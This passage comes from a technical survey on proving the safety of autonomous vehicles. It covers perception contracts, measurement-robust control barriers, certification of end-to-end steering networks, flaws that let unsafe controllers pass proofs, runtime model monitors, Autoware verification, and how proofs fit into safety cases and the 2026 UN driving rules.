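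- **Conformance:** in every state x and every environment covered, the estimate that the perception software actually produces lies in M(x).

A very large M is easy to conform to but makes the safety proof fail, while a very small M has the opposite problem.

The lane-keeping example shows how to find a suitable M. Suppose the controller's estimate of the lateral error e is wrong by p, and its estimate of the lateral velocity s is wrong by q. The steering rule then produces

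s′ = −(e + p) − 2(s + q) = −e − 2s − (p + 2q).

The errors push the car sideways just as a crosswind would. The set where V ≤ 0.5625 tolerates a push of about 0.4 m/s², so the contract can permit any estimate for which p + 2q is between −0.4 and 0.4. An offset error of 20 cm and a velocity error of 10 cm/s are just acceptable together. A real crosswind uses up part of the same allowance, so the estimates must be more accurate on a windy day.

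The correctness proof now involves only a few numbers, but conformance still depends on how a camera and a neural network behave. Common vision networks take small colour images, and in his thesis, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Hsieh (2023) calculates that the number of possible images has about 362,000 digits. He therefore treats the camera and the network as a single component that takes in the true position and outputs an estimate of it. This makes "correct" easy to define, because engineers can compare the estimate with the true position, but he estimates conformance from samples instead of proving it.

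Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built such a contract for a simulated electric vehicle on a straight road. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software estimates the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading error. The controller steers by the heading error plus a correction that grows with the distance. The researchers divided the possible states into pieces. In each piece, they used regression to find the typical estimate for each true value, then calculated the largest set of estimates around it that keeps the vehicle safe.

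A program-analysis tool then checked the controller's code with the contract in place of the camera and network. This check is a proof, but whether LaneNet's estimates fall inside the permitted sets is a statistical question, and the results varied with the conditions. The match was poor in some parts of the state space because the chosen invariant left little room for error. With finer pieces, a narrower range of environments and a different invariant, the match could exceed 90%. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues later synthesised contracts for lane tracking and for a robot that follows crop rows, and report in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the contracts generalised well to test images.

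Contracts can also preserve convergence. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) require a Lyapunov function to keep decreasing for every estimate the contract permits. They use this requirement to find the environmental conditions in which a vision-based system remains stable.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

The most detailed published test of a contract is a simulated aircraft landing. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) start the approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m. A neural network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

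The researchers varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm learns a contract from sampled images and calculates every state the aircraft could reach with any estimates the contract permits. If some of those states lie outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract. After 12 rounds, all the states reachable under the contract lay inside the boxes.

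That calculation is the proved part. The statistical part is that 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates satisfied the contract. A standard inequality limits how far such a sample can mislead:

true rate ≥ observed rate − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

except with probability δ. For n = 40,000 and δ = 0.001, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is at least 91.5% with 99.9% confidence. More samples would narrow this margin but would not bring the rate any closer to 100%.

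The safety theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, so 92% does not prove safety. The researchers also simulated 30 landings from random starting points in the accepted lighting conditions. About 98.6% of the estimates satisfied the contract, which left an average of roughly 14 violations per landing. All 30 landings stayed inside the boxes, although one left the calculated set of reachable states. The aircraft evidently recovers from occasional bad estimates, but the theorem does not explain why.

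The list of rejected lighting conditions may be more useful in practice than the percentage, because engineers could use it to define the operational design domain. As expected, the algorithm rejected most of the very dark and very bright conditions. It also rejected a region with nearly normal ambient light, where glare from the sun hid the key points on the runway, but kept a darker region where the sun made up for the weak ambient light. Of 10 simulated landings under rejected conditions, 8 left the boxes.

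All these rates apply only if the aircraft encounters states and lighting conditions in the same proportions as the samples. Li and colleagues list changes in those proportions as a limitation. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in January 2024 that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees in drone landings on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft.

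### Correcting the estimate while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which the car does not know while it drives. The software can invert the contract by computing, from an estimate y, the set of all states x for which y belongs to M(x). Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned such an inverse contract for a quadcopter's camera in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. A controller that used it landed the quadcopter safely on a pad, while a baseline controller without it failed the same task.

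Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply the idea to cars in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Their software picks the most dangerous of the possible states in the invariant set and gives it to the controller as the true state. The 83.6 m calculation does the same thing by hand. The researchers prove that the car stays in the invariant set, provided that the perception software conforms to the contract and that a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

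They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA on a car that combined lane keeping and cruise control. One network located the car ahead and another the lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them when it had perfect information, but only in the nine with clear skies when it relied on the camera. In fog and rain it hit the car ahead or left its lane, and in one example the network did not detect the vehicle ahead at all.

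The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the time to finish by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues found that in each of the other 12, the true state had at some point fallen outside the calculated set, so the theorem did not apply. They had learned the sets from about 5,000 examples, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The correction's success also depended on the steering controller. It made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. Some controllers may therefore tolerate gaps in the contract better than others, even though the theorem applies equally to all of them.

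### Barriers that allow for measurement error

A safety filter has the same problem as any other controller, because it evaluates its barrier condition at the estimated state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the condition itself. For a single command u, write the barrier's rate of change as h′ = A(x) + B(x)u. If the estimate x̂ is at most ε away from the true state, a *measurement-robust* barrier requires

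A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(K + L|u|) ≥ −γh(x̂).

K and L limit how much A + γh and B can change per unit of error. An error in B matters more when u is large, so stronger commands need a larger margin. A computer can still solve the filter's optimisation problem efficiently. Dean and colleagues prove that any controller keeps the true state in the safe set if it satisfies this condition and its commands vary smoothly enough.

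In car following, a distance error of 3 m reduces the stopping margin h by 3 m. At the starting speeds and a reported distance of 77.3 m, the filter with γ = 1 then requires braking at 1.9 m/s² instead of 1.4 m/s². When the reported margin is zero, it requires the same 5.5 m/s² as the ordinary filter does at h = −3 m, which is more than the brakes are guaranteed to deliver. But a car that has obeyed the rule never has a true margin of −3 m, so braking at 5 m/s² is still enough. Miao and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it discards possible states outside the invariant set.

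Dean and colleagues also rearrange the condition to calculate the largest error that is safe in each state. Engineers can then collect more training images where this limit is low. This requires a model of how the error falls as nearby examples accumulate. The researchers acknowledge that machine learning usually studies average error, whereas safety requires a limit on the error in every state.

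The researchers tested the robust filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When they added a constant error to its measured tilt, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter did not. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images supplied the position and tilt. The largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit of 0.2, so even this small experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers had also estimated the constants K and L from a grid of sample states.

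### Decisions that tolerate misperception

Before a risky manoeuvre such as overtaking, the software checks a *guard condition*, for example that an obstacle blocks the lane and no vehicle is approaching in the other one. The condition usually combines many observations, and some errors in them do not affect the result. If ten pedestrians are on a crossing, the car will stop even if the camera misses three of them. Fränzle and Hein use this tolerance to rewrite guard conditions so that perception errors do less harm.

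In one example, the road ahead is a grid of 15 cells, and every relevant obstacle covers exactly six. The obvious condition is that at least one cell contains an obstacle. Requiring at least two or at least six occupied cells would always give the same answer if perception were perfect, but these conditions behave very differently with real perception. Suppose the software detects an obstacle in an occupied cell 85% of the time and reports one in an empty cell 20% of the time.

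| Cells required | False alarm on an empty road | Detection of one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | more than 99.9% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells cuts false alarms by a factor of 16, but the car then misses one obstacle in six. Which row is best depends on whether swerving unnecessarily is more dangerous than failing to react. Fränzle and Hein describe how a solver could choose automatically by finding the equivalent condition that detects the most real cases while keeping false alarms below a given limit. They had not yet implemented the method.

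The figures depend on errors in different cells being independent, which Fränzle and Hein acknowledge is unrealistic for neighbouring cells. Fog or a dirty lens affects many cells at once, and if all 15 fail together, counting them does not help. Rewriting the condition can make wrong decisions rarer, but it doesn't restore a guarantee that covers every case.

### Steering directly from camera images

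In an *end-to-end* system, a single network converts camera images into driving commands, and there may be no intermediate estimate of the car's position for a perception contract to limit. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) instead examine how much bad visibility can change the steering command.

Four small steering networks were trained in the CARLA driving simulator, two for a highway and two for a city arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other also from fog, night and low sun. The car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour and had 0.67 m of room on each side.

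For each position along the route, the researchers rendered one image in clear conditions and one in, say, fog. They then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The parameter s sets the strength of the fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). Bound propagation, applied to 16 short intervals of s, gives an upper bound on how far the network's steering command can deviate from its command in clear conditions, at every fog strength from 0 to 1. The researchers average this deviation along the route and compare it with a tolerance of about 0.8° of steering angle. A constant error of that size would use up the 0.67 m in 1.85 seconds. If the average cannot exceed the tolerance, they certify the network for that condition.

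The table compares the certificates with laps that the networks drove at full strength.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed training | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear training | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
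| Arterial, mixed training | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

On the highway, the calculation matched the outcome of every drive. The certificates for clear conditions, which the table omits, are uninformative because the deviation there is zero by definition. On the arterial road, the calculation rejected two cases that the car drove successfully. It allows the fog or darkness to have a different strength at each of 133 positions, and some combinations push the average beyond the tolerance even though no single strength used at every position does. In the certified low-sun case, the car used nearly all the room it had.

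Testing a network only at the most extreme setting can miss the worst case. On the arterial road, the network trained in clear conditions had an average deviation of 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 times in full-strength low sun, so a test at full strength alone would have cleared both. The deviation was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times at a low-sun strength of 0.60.

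Ghalan and colleagues link these intermediate peaks to the car leaving its lane on every lap in both conditions. But those laps were at full strength, where the average deviation was within the tolerance, so the peaks cannot explain the failures. The failures suggest that the average leaves out something important. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

An average can hide a failure because errors to the left and right cancel. Suppose the steering is off by twice the tolerance to the left for 50 m and then equally far to the right for 50 m. The average is zero, but by the researchers' own formula the car leaves its lane after about 1.3 seconds. They chose the average because a test based on the worst single image rejected networks that drove well. They also fitted the 1.85-second constant to the point at which highway laps began to fail, so the agreement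 on the highway is not fully independent evidence. Any value of the constant within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times the lower would give the same highway results, and the researchers did not refit it for the arterial road.

The blended images also differ from images of real intermediate conditions. Suppose full fog leaves a nearby lane marking with 81% of its contrast and a distant one with 25%. Under the standard formula for uniform fog, fog half as dense would leave 90% and 50%. A blend needs s = 0.53 to match the nearby marking and s = 0.67 to match the distant one, so no single blend matches both. The certificate covers every blend but may not cover the images a camera would record in thinner fog.

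The study also does not establish an invariant of the closed loop. It examines images from positions along the driven route and measures how much the steering changes from the network's own clear-weather steering, which may be wrong. If the car drifts 40 cm to one side, the camera records different images, and the calculation does not show that the network would steer back. To prove an invariant, the researchers would need to cover the images from every position and heading in a chosen set.

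## How can we know that the real car matches the proved model?

KeYmaera X can confirm that a theorem follows from a model of a car, but not that the model describes the car accurately. The real car can therefore be unsafe even if the proof is correct. The model may contain a mistake that makes a dangerous controller look safe, or the car's brakes, sensors or software may not behave as the model assumes.

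### Unsafe controllers that pass the proof

Selvaraj and colleagues' lane-driving software relied on the assumption that obstacles never appear when the car is already too close to stop. The assumption is reasonable because no controller could cope without it. But *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can allow a dangerous controller to be proved safe.

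The design again has a main controller and a safety controller. In each round of the model, perception first reports the position of an obstacle, which is always at least the car's braking distance away. The faulty safety controller checks only that the car cannot hit the obstacle during the next period, even under full acceleration. It does not account for the distance the car would then need to stop.

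Suppose the car is standing 1 m from an obstacle. The period is 1 s, the greatest acceleration is 2 m/s² and the braking rate is 3 m/s². At full acceleration the car would travel exactly 1 m in one period, so the controller accepts a proposed acceleration of 1.8 m/s². A second later the car has covered 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left.

On a real road, the car hits the obstacle. In the model, the assumption applies again at the start of the next round and rules out any obstacle closer than 0.54 m, so the obstacle has to jump forward and the car never reaches it. KeYmaera X accepts the proof, using the invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle.

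Selvaraj and colleagues call such a controller *exploiting*. To rule it out, they also require a proof that, in every state of the invariant, the model allows the obstacle to stay where it is or move further away. The invariant above fails this test because it includes the state with 0.1 m left. A stronger invariant, that the obstacle is at least the braking distance away, passes, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the proof correctly fails. A corrected controller also reserves the distance needed to stop after accelerating. In the example, it requires 1 + 2²/6 = 1.67 m, so it brakes.

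The opposite mistake is to assume so much about the other components that the proof doesn't need the safety controller. Suppose the main controller never proposes an acceleration that would take the car further in one period than its braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car cannot hit it, and the proof succeeds even without the safety controller. In this model the car also starts from rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the assumption prevents it from ever moving.

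Selvaraj and colleagues call this controller *unchallenged*. They require a proof that, without the safety controller, some run would leave the invariant. Checking only that the model has at least one safe run doesn't expose the mistake, because a car that stands still passes that check. They used KeYmaera X to prove that their two conditions exclude both mistakes. A corrected driving model and an older model of the European Train Control System both met the conditions.

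The stronger invariant is also the largest controlled invariant set for this simple car. For some systems, control theory provides formulas for such sets, which give engineers a good first candidate invariant. But neither condition can show that 3 m/s² is the right figure for the brakes.

### What proofs about vehicles take for granted

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions behind the formal verification of vehicles:

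- The software knows the state of the world in the model's terms, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles to within some error.
- The designers have a complete model of what the vehicle and everyone around it might do in each state.
- The equations of motion predict the effects of these actions accurately enough.

The car-following proof uses measured distances and speeds, and it assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and that the ego car can brake at 5 m/s².

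Fulton and colleagues recommend that a vehicle check such assumptions continually while it drives. If it finds a mismatch, they suggest that it learn a better model and derive new, provably correct constraints from that model. Their exploratory experiments produced better constraints than the designers' original assumptions did, but they used an Atari game, which allows far more trial and error than driving on a road.

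### Comparing each step with the model

A *model monitor* checks whether the model allows what happened between two control decisions, and raises an alarm if it doesn't. It complements the runtime monitors described earlier, which test a command before the car carries it out. ModelPlex can derive both kinds.

Suppose the ego car is driving at 30 m/s and is commanded to brake at 5 m/s². Half a second later, the model allows a speed of at most 27.5 m/s. If the measured speed is 28 m/s, the brakes delivered only 4 m/s², so the monitor raises an alarm. If a car ahead slows from 25 m/s to below 21 m/s in the same half second, it has braked harder than the assumed limit of 8 m/s².

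The alarm sounds after the fault has occurred. If the cars were 55.9 m apart, the minimum distance for immediate braking, and the car ahead also braked at its limit, the stopping margin has by then fallen from zero to −2.9 m. Even if the brakes recover immediately, the ego car is still moving at 5.4 m/s when it reaches the 5 m limit. If the margin was at least 2.9 m before the fault, the car is still in the invariant set, and the theorem applies again as long as the model is correct from then on.

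Engineers can therefore guarantee safety after an alarm only under certain conditions. They could reserve an extra 3 m of margin to cover one half-second period of weak braking at this speed. If the brakes stay weak, only a proof that assumes weaker brakes applies.

Monitors don't fix the modelling errors either. Selvaraj and colleagues note that with an exploiting controller, the fallback comes too late, because the car has already accelerated too far by the time the monitor detects that the obstacle hasn't moved. With an unchallenged controller, the monitor might cause needless braking.

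A monitor also checks only the behavior that occurs during a drive. A car with worn brakes can cruise for hours without an alarm because gentle driving never requires braking at 5 m/s², so the first alarm may come during an emergency stop.

### A safety net verified down to machine code

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses both kinds of monitor for a vehicle that follows a planned path. The plan consists of waypoints, each with a position, a curvature for the path leading to it and a range of permitted speeds. Because no vehicle follows a curve exactly, the model widens the path into a strip with a tolerance ε.

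The researchers proved that the vehicle stays in the strip and that its speed is within the permitted range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. Avoiding collisions then depends on the planner choosing a strip free of obstacles. They also proved that a vehicle that has not yet passed its waypoint can always reach it. This proof uses the squared distance to the waypoint, which keeps falling, as a Lyapunov function does. The two proofs took 868 manual interactions, but KeYmaera X can now repeat them in under two minutes.

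These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds numbers. In car following, the exact distance required to hold the speed is 70.9375 m. If a programmer entered 70.9 m instead, the car could hold its speed when it was almost 4 cm too close. A tool called VeriPhy translates the monitors and the braking fallback into machine code and proves that the guarantee still holds for that code, including the effects of rounding. As with the earlier runtime monitors, the ordinary steering software needs no proof.

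Bohrer and colleagues tested this safety net with a tolerance of 1 m in AirSim, a driving simulator they had not built. The table shows the results for the controller with the fewest alarms overall.

| Course | Average speed | Commands that failed the check | Departures from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Large clover | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |

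The vehicle had no safety violations on any course. The researchers conclude that the formal guarantee applies most of the time. That is true of the two slow courses, but on the fast one the vehicle had trouble tracking the path and departed from the model in two thirds of the checks. The lack of violations there is therefore mostly an experimental result rather than a proved one. For comparison, amateur human drivers departed from the model in 21% to 48% of checks.

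The guarantee assumes perfect sensing, and the researchers left tests on real hardware to future work. They also found that more aggressive controllers violated the model's assumptions more often, so the guarantee may apply less of the time when the car drives faster.

### Does Autoware behave like its model?

In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Daisuke Ishii adapted Bohrer and colleagues' model to the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The controller turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands.

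A detailed model of this component contains trigonometric functions, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii therefore proved safety and liveness for a simplified model that allows any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions. The simplified model covers a stretch of driving, and its safety theorem applies, if the vehicle starts in a permitted state and every command meets the conditions.

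To find out how often this happens, Ishii modified Autoware to publish the necessary data and ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, a district of Tokyo. Each task ran in a simple simulator and in a more detailed one, AWSIM. A program divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each leading to one waypoint, and checked the conditions. The table shows the results for tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

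| Result for a stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met every condition and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every condition but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not start in a permitted state | 9.4% | 11.2% |

Given the theorem, we would expect the zeros in the second row, because a vehicle that stays in the strip and keeps moving must pass close to the waypoint. The zeros are evidence that the model, the simulators and the recordings agree.

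Ishii repeated the analysis with 42 combinations of tolerances. Position tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 m with a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s gave the best agreement between meeting the conditions and reaching the target. Ishii reports these figures as Autoware's accuracy, but some stretches missed the target even with these tolerances, so the figures are not a limit on Autoware's error. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, the share of stretches in the first row fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM.

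The table also omits 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Ishii could not determine the exact cause of the AWSIM failures, although they tended to occur in bends with a radius of less than 5 m. Omitting these tasks does not affect the comparison between model and recordings, but the failures would matter to a passenger.

The study limited commanded acceleration and braking to 1 m/s², so it doesn't cover emergency stops. It also leaves collision avoidance to future work.

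Monitoring recorded runs is a form of testing. If a stretch of driving met every condition, the theorem explains why it went well. But the next stretch may break a condition, and a program that reads recordings afterwards cannot intervene when it does. Such monitoring still provides more information per mile than counting crashes. Cars probably violate a model's assumptions far more often than they crash, so engineers can discover a mismatch without the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure rare accidents.

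### Where a proof fits in a safety case

Approvers have to judge the whole car, but a proof covers only part of it. Manufacturers make the case for the whole car in a *safety case*. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues note in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2026) that "safe" here means the absence of unreasonable risk. This is a weaker requirement than robust safety, which allows no collisions under the permitted disturbances.

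The car-following theorem could support the claim that the car avoids rear-end collisions if certain assumptions hold. The safety case would then need evidence for each assumption.

| Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The ego car can always brake at 5 m/s² | Brake tests on wet roads and with worn parts |
| The car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | Recordings of traffic |
| The controller acts at least every 0.5 s | Timing analysis of the software and computer |
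| The distance error is at most 3 m and each speed error at most 1 m/s | Perception tests throughout the operational design domain |
| The code matches the proved controller | Verified translation or a check of the finished code |

Much of this evidence is statistical, so the safety case as a whole cannot offer the certainty of the theorem.

Loba and colleagues argue that engineers should develop the safety argument together with the car. Engineers who collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias the researchers link to serious incidents in aviation. A finished proof could create the same bias if a team with a good theorem about braking neglected hazards the theorem doesn't cover. A manufacturer may also have to defend the safety argument in a liability case after an accident.

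### Standards and regulations

Two international standards cover much of the subject. ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software, while ISO 21448 deals with dangerous behaviour that occurs without any such fault, for example when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian. According to Ishii's study, both recommend formal or quantitative assurance.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of both standards, based on work on BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. ISO 26262 assumes that the specification of the driving function is already safe. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, neither the analysis nor a proof will identify potholes as a hazard.

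ISO 26262 also expects engineers to correct every error they find, which is impossible for perception. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 m, with a distance error of at most 1 m. Intensive testing will always find cases that violate this requirement. ISO 21448 does address perception. For cars that don't rely on an attentive driver, it suggests dividing the vehicle's acceptable risk among its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do this.

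A proof about a controller fits most naturally into ISO 26262 compliance work, where it can show that the software meets a precise requirement. The proof's assumptions about sensors and traffic fall mainly under ISO 21448.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules under two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of about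 a month.

The rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists the main duties of manufacturers:

- They must run a safety management system.
- They must validate the system in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.
- They must document a comprehensive safety case.
- They must monitor and report on the vehicles' safety after deployment.

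At a UN session in March, a Japanese delegate explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

These summaries don't mention mathematical proofs, either as a requirement or as a substitute for testing. A manufacturer could presumably include a proof in its safety case, but would still have to do the tests. The rules also require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, because simulators can be wrong, as the false crashes in Prebet and colleagues' simulator show.

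China has also completed its own mandatory standard for automated driving, which was going through approval in June 2026, according to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. The standard sets minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation and adds standardised test scenarios. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning and cautions against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

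### Do manufacturers rely on proofs or statistics?

Manufacturers publish mainly statistical evidence about whole vehicles. BMW's system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For its approval, Werling and colleagues estimated how often individual components fail and how often dangerous situations occur, then used simulation to calculate the overall risk. They rejected relying on road testing alone because it would require too much mileage.

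Knowing how a car is designed can reduce the amount of testing it needs. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the car doesn't brake is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the car as a whole would require about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

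Like a proof, this calculation depends on a model. If heavy spray blinds all three sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters will probably not include such a case.

Waymo's published comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers is statistical too, but it doesn't show how much the company uses proofs during development. Other companies do work on formal guarantees. Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and two of the four researchers behind the work on exploiting controllers work at Zenseact. Both companies' work covers specific driving decisions, not the safety of a complete vehicle.

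A software update also affects the two kinds of evidence differently. Fulton and colleagues argue that under a purely statistical approach, even a slight modification should require complete recertification. A proof of a control envelope remains valid after an update to the planning software, as long as a verified monitor still keeps every command inside the envelope and the car's physical properties have not changed.
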